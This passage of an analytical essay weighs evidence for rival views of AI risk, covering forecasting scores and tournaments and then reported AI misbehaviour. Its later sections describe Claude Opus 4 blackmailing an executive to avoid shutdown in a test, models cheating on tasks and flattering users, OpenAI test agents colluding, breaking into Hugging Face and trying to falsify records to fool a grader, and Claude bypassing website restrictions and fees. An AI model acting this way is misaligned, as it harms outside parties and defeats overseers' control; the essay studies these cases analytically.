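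Narayanan and Kapoor make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, but this is much harder to test. An experimenter would have to compare AI with trained human persuaders at getting people to give up something that matters to them. Chatbots that feed users' delusions show that AI can influence people in ways that harm them, but not that it does so better than a skilled cult leader or swindler. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened by September 2025. That is at most weak support for their prediction, since campaigns could fail to use a persuasive tool, or use it without anyone noticing.

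### Building tests before the answer is known

The joint statement ended by saying that its authors were still working together on measurements to distinguish their two futures. CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) has a similar purpose but is separate from that joint effort. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, the 2026 paper that launched CRUX, describes collaborators from government, academia and nonprofits who have a range of expectations about AI. Princeton's *Arvind Narayanan introduces CRUX, a platform to evaluate frontier AI capabilities* (2026) names 17 of the paper's authors, including Narayanan and Kapoor, and none of the 17 wrote AI 2027.

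CRUX gives AI agents long, messy tasks without a simple answer key. Its experiments produced the research papers that the expert reviewers rejected. Kapoor and colleagues think the gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones is growing. Whether that gap persists could become a crux for both sides, because AI research, which companies hope to automate, includes many open-ended tasks. If it persists, self-improvement should be slower than AI 2027 predicts. If it closes quickly, Narayanan and Kapoor would lose one of their main reasons for doubting that self-improvement is near.

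The 2026 rejections favour Narayanan and Kapoor only slightly, because authors who expect strong AGI in the 2030s could also have expected those papers to fail. Future results could be much stronger evidence. CRUX plans to repeat the evaluations regularly with better models, so each side could predict now how likely reviewers are to accept an agent's paper in 2027, 2028 and 2029.

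## Whether accurate short-term forecasts make long-term risk estimates more credible

When a forecast comes due, people can ask which hypothesis made the result more probable, as measured by a likelihood ratio. They can also ask who predicted the result, and trust that person more on other questions. The second approach is easier because nobody has to work out what each theory implies, but it requires the extra assumption that whatever made the person right this time will also make them right about the question in dispute.

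Suppose someone predicted in 2021 that an AI would soon reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, and also that advanced AI will escape human control. An AI reaching that level is evidence that AI is improving quickly, no matter who predicted it. The result supports the claim about control only if fast progress makes a loss of control more likely, or if predicting the result took skill that also applies to questions about control.

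### How to score a forecaster

The Brier score, the squared-error measure that ForecastBench uses, is a "proper" scoring rule. This means that people get the best score they can expect by stating the probability they actually believe. For someone who believes an event has a probability p but states q, the expected score is:

expected score = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is zero only when q equals p, so an honest answer gives the lowest expected score. Someone who believes the probability is 10% can expect a score of 0.09 if they say 10%, 0.10 if they say 0%, and 0.25 if they say 50%.

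In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so. Experts gave it 8.6%. The superforecasters' Brier score on this question, where lower is better, is (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, and the experts' is about 0.84. Both scores are bad, but the outcome favours the experts by a likelihood ratio of about 3.7. If no AI had succeeded, both scores would have been below 0.01.

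The Brier score barely distinguishes between forecasters who disagree about the chance of rare disasters if none of the disasters happens. Suppose one person gives each of ten disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 5% chance. If none happens, they score 0.0001 and 0.0025, both close to the perfect score of 0, although the second person thought each disaster was five times as likely. Even if the ten events are independent, this outcome is only about 1.5 times as likely under the first person's forecasts as under the second's.

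### The first results of the 2022 tournament

Those olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

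| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the mathematics olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these four results were independent, they would together favour the experts' expectations by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on better language models, so the real ratio is probably much closer to that for a single question, which is between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

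Superforecasters had made a similar error before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes an experiment by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt that tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress by more than anyone else. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better at judging their own uncertainty, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

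Across all 38 questions, however, the tournament's superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. On the climate technology questions, both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air by more than the superforecasters did. The experts expected faster change on both these questions and the AI ones, which made them more accurate only on AI. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to expect fast change.

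Individual participants did much better than educated members of the public but did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute says this is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A person can score well on such questions without understanding the subject.

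The institute also compared each participant's short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks, including AI. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate participants were not consistently more worried or less worried than the rest.

The tournament's result does not support either side's claim to be better at forecasting in general, which is a problem for a common argument on each side. Skeptics often cite superforecasters' records as a reason to accept their low estimates of extinction risk, and a commenter on the 2023 adversarial collaboration argued similarly. People who fear catastrophe can reply that superforecasters were badly wrong about AI.

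This result also does not show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-term risk. A score from 38 questions depends heavily on luck, which hides real correlations. Suppose lasting skill accounts for only a tenth of the variation in people's scores and has a correlation of 0.4 with low estimates of risk. The correlation between scores and estimates would then be about 0.13. With 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations up to 0.15, so a study of this size could easily miss the relationship. The questions also covered subjects other than AI, such as nuclear weapons and carbon capture, so the score would be a poor measure of any skill specific to AI.

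*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also reports that people in the tournament who were very worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Karger and colleagues think this is what would happen if people looked for evidence that confirmed their views once there was little risk of an embarrassing result. They may be right, but the joint statement in Asterisk offers another explanation. If both sides expect roughly normal progress until strong AGI arrives, honest people on both sides would give similar short-term forecasts and very different long-term ones.

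A second study avoids the problem of mixed subjects because all its questions were about AI. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 421 people predicted test scores, revenue and other measures for the end of 2025. On the tests related to AI research, those who expected AI to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 scored slightly worse than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Three quarters of the respondents thought there was more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction, so the study provides little evidence about how skeptics would have done.

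The respondents predicted most test scores well, but they were worse at predicting AI's effects outside the laboratory. For example, their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, and it was $30.4 billion. They also overestimated, by a factor of about three, how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

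The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A yes would favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters' by only about 1.1 to 1.

### How fast reality is following "AI 2027"

The AI Futures Project wrote "AI 2027" as a story rather than a list of probabilities, so it could not grade the predictions with a Brier score. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) instead compares the speed of real progress with the speed in the story. In February 2026 the project put the overall pace at about 65% of the story's and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

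The headline figure depends on how the authors combined the measures. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged within each category first and then across categories. They explained that computing power matters less to them than what AI can do with it. That is reasonable, but another defensible method gives a noticeably higher figure. A simple average of the 15 predictions would have been 75%, and their median was 84%.

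Individual measures also had problems, including the length of programming task that AI can complete 80% of the time. Progress on this measure was slightly ahead of the path that the authors' model implied in April 2025, but only 66% as fast as the path on a graph they published. The two comparisons differ because the graph contained an error.

The story depends most on how much AI speeds up AI research, because this feedback leads to its superintelligence. This speedup is also one of the hardest things to measure. When the authors revisited it in August, the evidence on how much AI speeds up programming ranged from 1.04 times, at the bottom of a METR study's range, to 4 times in a survey of Anthropic's staff. The authors had also lowered their estimate of the research speedup at the start of the story, which was the main reason it now seemed to be behind schedule.

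In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the method, and used 75% to work out dates. The rise from 65% does not show that progress sped up, because the project had changed which predictions it counted. It had removed some old ones, including test scores for mid-2025. One of these was a clear miss, since the story had AI solving 85% of the problems on a programming test called SWE-bench Verified by then, and the best real score was 74.5%. The project had also removed predictions about computing power, which had mostly been on schedule, so it is hard to tell which way the changes moved the overall figure. It counted the story's account of China as a miss, because the Chinese government does not seem to have merged the country's AI projects as the story describes.

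The *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an independent count, similarly found in April that 27 of 53 predictions (51%) were confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Only four were behind, and the rest were still emerging or too early to test, so the success rate among the 31 predictions with a clear verdict was 87%. The tracker also found that some dangers had arrived before the general abilities that were supposed to produce them. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws by itself, about a year before an AI does so in the story. This is a success for the prediction, but it is also some evidence against the story's account of what causes what.

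Progress at 75% of the story's pace counts only slightly against its authors, because not all of them expected it to come true on time. One of them said in a comment on *My AI Predictions for 2027* that the story was roughly their 80th percentile for speed, meaning they saw about an 80% chance that progress would be slower. The result counts more heavily against people who expected AI to stall.

The larger difficulty is that the authors assume the rest of the story will also happen, only more slowly. They calculate that at 75% speed, AI will be able to replace a leading company's human programmers in mid-2027. In the story, though, progress is rapid but fairly ordinary in 2025 and 2026, and the break with the past comes in 2027. Progress at three quarters of the predicted speed before the break is good evidence about those earlier years, but it cannot show whether the break will happen, or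 whether an AI would then turn against its makers.

### Kokotajlo's earlier scenario

Supporters of "AI 2027" also point to an earlier success by Kokotajlo. In August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he published *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote an imagined history of 2022, then treated it as true when writing 2023, and continued this way to 2026. Alexander opened Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* with this essay and wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then noted some exceptions. The summary of "AI 2027" that forum user Manuel reposted also lists "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed the scenario.

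*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) graded 35 of the essay's predictions for 2022 to 2024. By its yearly counts, 19 were right, nine were partly right or ambiguous, and seven were wrong. The share that was fully right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. The grader spent about an hour grading, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after hearing from Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote "AI 2027" with Kokotajlo. The exact totals therefore mean little, but the successes are impressive. Kokotajlo correctly estimated how much computing power the largest training run would use in 2024, and he foresaw that developers would turn from making models bigger to letting them work longer before answering.

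The grader thought the technical predictions were generally more accurate than those about society. Kokotajlo largely agreed when Collier (2026) went through the essay with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had expected a flood of AI propaganda, with American liberals and conservatives using separate technology, and said he had "basically missed this." He had also expected new chip factories to open much sooner than they did. But he was too cautious about chatbot use, predicting that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots by 2026 when, by his account, the number was already in the billions.

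Luck is a poor explanation for the accuracy of Kokotajlo's essay, although we don't know how many other people wrote scenarios in 2021 that were wrong and are now forgotten. If many did, one scenario would probably have looked impressive by luck. But Kokotajlo got a whole sequence right, from models that predict text to chatbots, then models that reason in writing, then agents. People who had thought language models were a dead end did much worse.

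Collier asked him how much this should raise people's confidence in "AI 2027". "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he replied. He pointed out that "AI 2027" covers fewer years but more technological change, including new kinds of AI and an intelligence explosion, which should make it harder to get right. Kokotajlo had meant to continue the 2021 essay until the story reached a singularity, extinction or utopia, but he published only the years up to 2026, so it ended before anything comparable could happen.

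### A skeptic's scorecard

The roboticist Rodney Brooks also has a long record, but it supports the opposite view. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Many give the earliest year in which an event might happen. In the eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he concludes that his predictions have held up well and that he was, if anything, slightly too optimistic.

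Brooks also grades his own predictions, and some of his successes were easier than they look. A prediction that something will not happen before 2030 seems to be right every year until then. He also takes some credit for predicting that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023 and would grow out of a paper that already existed. He admits he had no idea it would be language models, so many other inventions would have fitted the prediction equally well.

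In 2025 Brooks added a category called "hemming and hawing", for achievements that seem to have come earlier than he predicted but rely on hidden human help. Such a category could excuse almost any mistake, but Brooks has a good example of why it is needed. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars blocked junctions where the traffic lights had gone out. Waymo explained that its cars sometimes send requests for confirmation at dark signals and that these requests had piled up. Brooks takes this to mean that people had to look at the cars' camera images and tell the cars what to do.

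He also reports his misses, including his failure to foresee how often SpaceX would launch its Falcon 9 rocket. Launches grew 38% a year for eight years, which shows that a complex physical technology can sometimes spread very quickly.

Kokotajlo and Brooks both have good forecasting records but hold conflicting views of AI's future, so a good record is not enough to make such a view credible. Their records are compatible because they mostly cover different things. Kokotajlo was good at predicting what language models would be able to do, and Brooks at predicting how slowly machines would come into use in the physical world. Kokotajlo's mistake about chip factories is the kind Brooks warns against when he says people confuse the speed of research with the speed of deployment. Neither record contains much evidence about whether people will be able to control a system more capable than they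 are.

### From the pace of progress to control

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AI more capable than humans will arrive within ten years, a 30% chance that such an AI would have harmful aims, and a 30% chance that people would then fail to stop it. Their probability of catastrophe within that period is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. Now suppose they conclude from Kokotajlo's record that he is right about pace, and raise the first figure to 90%. Their estimate rises to 8.1%. Even if they became certain about pace, it would be only 9%, because the record has not changed the other two figures.

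Fast progress can also affect those figures, because it leaves less time for safety research. If the person raised each of them to 40% as well, the total would be 14.4%. That increase would come from an argument about time, which other people can examine, rather than from Kokotajlo's reputation.

Forecasting skill does carry over between subjects, but it seems to weaken quickly as the subject changes. A supporter could argue that good forecasters have general skills, such as following evidence and ignoring fashion, which would help with alignment too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that a tournament from 2011 to 2015 showed that tracking people's accuracy can identify forecasters who do much better than others. But superforecasters earned their reputation by predicting world events, and many of them then underestimated AI. Kokotajlo was good on technology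 and weaker on its social effects within a single essay. Judging what test scores show about alignment is a bigger change of subject than either of these.

Kokotajlo's weaker area, social questions, also matters for control, which depends partly on whether companies pause after a warning and whether governments act on it. Someone who predicts AI's abilities well could still misjudge whether the danger is manageable if they are wrong about how institutions will behave.

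A forecaster's track record would make their estimate of the risk of catastrophe more credible only if it included claims about the steps that could lead from today's AI to catastrophe. The table lists some of these claims, with forecasts that could test them within a few years.

| Intermediate claim | Forecast that would test it |
|---|---|
| Training gives more capable models the aims their makers intend | How often the next generation of models will break clear instructions in real use |
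| Developers can find aims that a model hides | How many hidden aims auditors will find in models that other researchers have trained to have them |
| AI research can speed itself up greatly | How much faster researchers will work with AI in controlled trials |
| People respond to warnings in time | How long companies will keep using a model after they find a serious fault in it |
| Organizations keep control of important decisions | What share of a bank's loans or a hospital's prescriptions people will still approve |

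Existing forecasting records contain few predictions about what AI models will try to do. Epoch AI's respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' dangers, but those ratings mostly concern what a model could do. "AI 2027" predicted that late 2025 would bring no further incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. The prediction excluded incidents that users provoked. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, then called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had asked it. The "AI 2027" authors could not decide how far this counted against their prediction.

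## AI misbehaviour that opposed camps both cite as confirmation

Yudkowsky and Soares were less hesitant about Grok. In the online supplement to their book, they put its antisemitic outburst on a list of six kinds of misbehaviour which show, they argue, that AIs "steer in alien directions that only mostly coincide with helpfulness." Barnett and colleagues quote the list in order to dispute it. The other five items are:

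- Claude Opus 4 blackmailing people, scheming and writing self-spreading programs
- several AI models choosing to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic invented
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks
- ChatGPT becoming extremely flattering after an update
- chatbots driving users to delusion, psychosis and suicide

Yudkowsky and Soares say that these cases look just like what their "alien drives" theory predicts. On this theory, training leaves an AI with strange motives that only partly overlap with what its makers wanted. Barnett and colleagues reply that a "human drives" theory fits every case better. They point out that Hitler was human, and they consider the other cases just as human.

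The two sides compare the alien drives theory with different rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast it with the theory that "it's easy to make AIs nice", which they attribute to AI companies. A list of misbehaviour can be good evidence against that theory without showing whether the motives are alien or human, so both sides could be right. Barnett and colleagues add that such behaviour is rare, since most chatbots, like most people, are not wildly antisemitic.

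Neither side had predicted the whole list. The argument that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off is older than language models, so Yudkowsky and Soares deserve some credit for the items about self-preservation. But that argument did not imply that a chatbot would praise Hitler. Barnett and colleagues proposed human drives as the explanation in November 2025, after all six incidents had happened, so their theory has so far only accounted for incidents that were already known.

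Both labels are also vague enough to fit almost anything. People have already done nearly every harmful thing a chatbot can do with words, and any departure from helpfulness can seem alien to someone who expects alien motives. S.K. offers some stranger examples. A version of ChatGPT developed a persona obsessed with spirals, and some Claude models tend to drift into mystical talk, called "spiritual bliss", though people have founded mystical movements too.

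A more useful test is whether an ordinary person in the same position would have done the same thing. S.K. applies this test to Grok, which called itself MechaHitler, allegedly because its instructions told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Almost nobody given that instruction at work would do the same. Flattery looks much more human by this test, because employees flatter their bosses. Cheating on a coding task does too. These misbehaviours therefore probably have several causes, and one theory need not explain them all.

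The flattery is also relevant to Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison of training to evolution. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution could shape the brain only through genes, which contain none of what a person learns, whereas training adjusts every number in a network directly. They think training is more like an upbringing and conclude that "you do get what you train for," since a child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably come to condemn it.

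OpenAI seems to have got the behaviour its training rewarded, which was pleasing users. S.K. notes that this violated the company's published rules for its models, so OpenAI did not get what it wanted. S.K. also cites a test on which Kimi K2, whose developers had not trained it to flatter people, was less than half as sycophantic as its nearest competitor. Kimi graded its own answers, which weakens the result. If flattery depends this much on what developers reward, they can probably reduce it by rewarding something else. Yudkowsky and Soares can still say that developers will not always notice when what they reward differs from what they want.

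### The blackmail experiment

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers tested Claude and models from other companies by giving them control of email at a fictional company. In the best-known version, the model learns from the emails that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and that the same executive is having an affair. The researchers designed the scenario so that the model had little choice but to accept the shutdown or threaten to expose the affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in up to 96% of runs, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Haiku 4.5 Achieves Perfect Alignment Evaluation Score*.

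*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers read human abilities into the animals' behaviour, relied on anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what would count as language. Summerfield and colleagues found similar faults in the AI studies, along with a shortage of control conditions. A good control for the blackmail test would change one detail at a time, such as giving the model an honest way to object or making the executive's secret useless as a threat. The word "blackmail" also suggests a motive, but the researchers observed only a threatening email in an invented story.

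Despite these criticisms, the 96% rate refutes the claim that training had ruled out blackmail. It does not estimate how often Claude would blackmail a real person, because the researchers had searched for a situation that would produce the behaviour. The model may also have been playing the part that the story seemed to call for, although one of Anthropic's own results counts against this. When the researchers asked Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed in 55% of runs where it concluded that it was real and 6.5% of runs where it concluded that it was being tested. If the model had only been playing along with a story, it should not have blackmailed so much less often when it thought the scenario was a test.

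Anthropic later proposed an explanation other than alien or human drives. It believes the model originally learned to blackmail from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's follow-up work, and heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test.

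That is an improvement, but it does not confirm the explanation, because a fix can work without showing what caused the problem. The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. When Haiku 4.5 came out, Anthropic declined to publish its full results on these scenarios, because the model had often remarked that they were tests and the company did not trust that its behaviour was representative. In a further 2026 study, Anthropic described newer ways in which models pursue their own motivations against a user's instructions, such as protecting another model or steering a human coworker. Barnett and colleagues can cite the fault that developers fixed within months, while Yudkowsky and Soares can cite these newer behaviours.

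One finding slightly favours the view that the model has human drives. In an unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of internal activity that they called a "desperation" signal. It rose under pressure and made both blackmail and cheating more likely, according to Blockport's *Anthropic probed Claude AI that planned blackmail, cheated*. Desperate people also do things they would otherwise avoid. But a model trained on human writing must be able to represent desperation to write about desperate characters, so the signal also fits the view that the model was imitating such a character.

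### Telling alien drives from human ones

The table lists four experiments on which the explanations differ. The predictions are a reconstruction, since neither side has published its own.

| Experiment | Alien drives | Human drives | Imitation of stories about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model without stories about hostile AI | Blackmail continues | Blackmail continues | Blackmail mostly stops |
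| Relieve the pressure in ways that calm people, such as a fair hearing | No consistent effect | Less misconduct | Little effect unless the plot changes |
| Do much more training by reward, which dilutes the influence of human writing | Motives become less like people's | Motives stay recognisable | Storybook behaviour fades |
| Ask people to predict what a model will do when it has free time and no task | People predict badly | People predict well | Science fiction readers predict best |

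The last experiment would address the vagueness of both labels. Someone could show a panel of ordinary people an unfamiliar situation, ask what a person would do in it, and see how often the model did the same. If close agreement had a probability of 0.7 under human drives and 0.2 under alien drives, finding it would favour human drives by 3.5 to 1, and not finding it would favour alien drives by about 2.7 to 1. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a mature AI's preferences are "practically impossible to predict", so they could not be expected to forecast the model's choices, but they could predict that the panel would fail to do so.

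Even clear evidence that AIs have human-like drives might not settle whether they are safe. Barnett and colleagues argue that if superintelligent humans would be acceptable, as Yudkowsky and Soares seem to think, then so would superintelligent AIs with similar morals. S.K. replies that making such AIs safe could be no easier than it would have been to stop the Germans from embracing Nazism. The reply has some force, because people with ordinary human motives have done terrible things when nobody could stop them. But human drives would at least be familiar, and people have long experience of building institutions to restrain them.

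### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

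The agents were taking a test of hacking skill. An estimated 30% to 40% of the test's targets have no usable weakness of the required kind, so many agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the permitted way. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers by cheating, but they held back from submitting them because they believed an automated grader would check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the grader. There was no such check, so they could have had perfect scores by submitting their answers.

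The attack can be read as a warning of catastrophe, as corporate misconduct or as a routine accident, and each reading has some basis. Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the Noema essay and Narayanan and Kapoor's original paper were all published before the attack, so none of them comments on it. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The phrase implies that future systems could do worse. In a lawsuit filed in November, California alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The ethics-focused camp makes a similar criticism of AI companies in general, although the state does not speak for that camp.

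The evidence for unintended goals is strong. The agents' instructions limited them to one way of solving each task, and many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." During the main phase, more than 90% of the agents using the message board joined in. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and no agent alerted one. Ethical doubts occasionally had an effect. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher under false pretences.

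MIRI had expected commercial demand to produce AIs that pursue objectives despite obstacles, as these agents did. But their objective was to pass a test, and Wijk and colleagues found no sign of a longer-term plan. To fool the automated grader, the agents researched how to falsify their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small trial falsifications. The investigators found only rare and weak attempts to avoid detection by people. This behaviour poorly matches that of the AI Bostrom described, which behaves well until it can win, and what Greenblatt, one of the investigators, had earlier called scheming. The agents' cooperation may also have an innocent explanation, since one researcher said that training had taught them to work together in some situations.

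California's case depends on what OpenAI should have foreseen. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. On July 4 their activity caused an outage, and during its investigation the company addressed a flaw that had let agents take control of an internal system. OpenAI replaced that system and approved new experiments on July 7. The agents that attacked Hugging Face began communicating the next day. Virtualization Review (2026) reports that OpenAI had also switched off the safety filters that normally restrict hacking. Developers commonly do this to measure a model's abilities, but it makes secure isolation more important. Wijk and colleagues did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so their investigation supports the charge of negligence only indirectly.

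The break-in can also be read as an ordinary security failure. The agents used login details that someone had left exposed on the internet, as a human intruder might have. Fortune (2026) quotes Kok Tin Gan, co-founder of a cybersecurity firm, as saying that security increasingly depends on what authority an agent has and which of its actions need approval. A security failure explains how the agents could get in, but not why hundreds of them tried. Negligence doesn't explain that either, because it concerns what OpenAI did about a danger rather than what the danger was. All three readings can therefore be correct, and California could win in court without weakening the case that the agents had unintended goals.

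The break-in is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain, because they say that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, and most of these agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never released. But the break-in also led OpenAI to impose stricter controls and bring in outside investigators, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor would expect companies to learn from an early accident.

A longer inquiry could narrow the possibilities. According to The Decoder, METR wants such inquiries to ask, among other things, whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. Other companies' models probably have the same tendency if ordinary rewards for passing tests produced it, but the break-in is weaker evidence about AI in general if the cause was peculiar to one research model. Wijk and colleagues could not examine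 either question. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, although agents running on Sol had taken part in the attack. They acknowledge that it might have misled them.

### How far the break-in should move anyone

Suppose someone considers the catastrophic-risk and normal-technology views equally likely and splits each into two equally likely versions. The table gives an illustrative probability, under each version, that agents would break into another company during a test in 2026. It leaves out the ethics-focused view because someone could hold it alongside any of the four versions.

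| Version | Probability of a break-in | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk: AIs hide bad aims until they can win | 0.05 | 25% | 4.3% |
| Catastrophic-risk: AIs chase high scores by any means | 0.60 | 25% | 52.2% |
| Normal-technology: companies keep unproven agents under tight control | 0.05 | 25% | 4.3% |
| Normal-technology: careless testing causes accidents until practices improve | 0.45 | 25% | 39.1% |

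The probability of the break-in is 0.325 on the catastrophic-risk view, averaged across its two versions, and 0.25 on the normal-technology view. This likelihood ratio of 1.3 raises this person's confidence in the catastrophic-risk view only from 50% to about 57%. The break-in shifts beliefs much more within each view, favouring score-chasing over hidden aims by 12 to 1 and careless testing over tight control by 9 to 1. Two people from opposite camps could therefore both learn a great deal from it and still disagree about catastrophe almost as much as before.

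The modest ratio between the camps also depends on how each view is divided into versions, so it can easily change by accident when nothing about the world has changed. Suppose the version in which AIs hide bad aims is split in two, according to whether training rewarded concealment or the AIs worked out its advantages for themselves. The catastrophic-risk view then has three versions, under which the probability of the break-in is 0.05, 0.05 and 0.60. If all three get equal weight, the average falls to 0.233 and the break-in slightly favours the normal-technology view. Splitting the version about tight control instead would raise the ratio in favour of the catastrophic-risk view to almost 1.8.

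To avoid this, the new versions have to share the weight of the version they came from. If hidden aims had half of the weight before the split, each new version should get a quarter, and the average stays at 0.325. This rule does not determine what the original weight should have been. If someone had given hidden aims 80% of the weight within the catastrophic-risk view, their average would be only 0.16, and the break-in would favour the normal-technology view by about 1.6 to 1. People who warned mainly of patient, secretive AIs therefore cannot claim as much support from the break-in as people who warned of reckless ones.

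### Claude on real websites

Three months later, on October 9, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes things that Claude did on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. The company said that the impact was minimal and that these cases were much less severe than the security incidents it had reported earlier. It classed most of them as forms of "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

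The three worldviews' main texts also predate this report, so their readings of it have to be inferred from those texts. The low impact of the actions it describes fits the normal-technology view, on which organizations discover that a system is unreliable while the stakes are small. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and built tools that, in its tests, blocked every action described. Claude's working around restrictions fits the catastrophic-risk view. In one case, while helping with a statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 obtained data from a state agency without paying the required fee. Ethics-focused critics could point out that public bodies bore the consequences and that a private company decided when to tell them.

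Newspapers and websites could also choose which part to emphasise. Moon's (2026) headline was *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, while Anthropic's own title refers only to "unintended model actions", and neither is false. The harm an action does depends on what the model can reach and on luck, as well as on the model's tendency to overstep, so low impact is weak evidence that the tendency is weak.

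The false tip in Philadelphia shows how little we can learn from an incident's outcome. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in a police form saying that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it did not harm the investigation. But Anthropic did not discover the tip for 72 days, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable." Conrad Stosz of Transluce, which works on AI oversight, welcomed the disclosure and said that it showed the need for independent verification.

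This case is also weak evidence of a drive to get around obstacles. Anthropic's instructions had ruled out several things, including creating accounts and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The company thinks the model was producing sample text, not trying to mislead anyone. Avoiding a fee is different, because there the model did get around an obstacle. Counting both as examples of one tendency would make the evidence for it look stronger than it is.

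Anthropic's earlier incidents help to test several possible narrower explanations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. In July, Anthropic had called the cases then known closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. The Next Web similarly concluded in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that no model had decided to break out.

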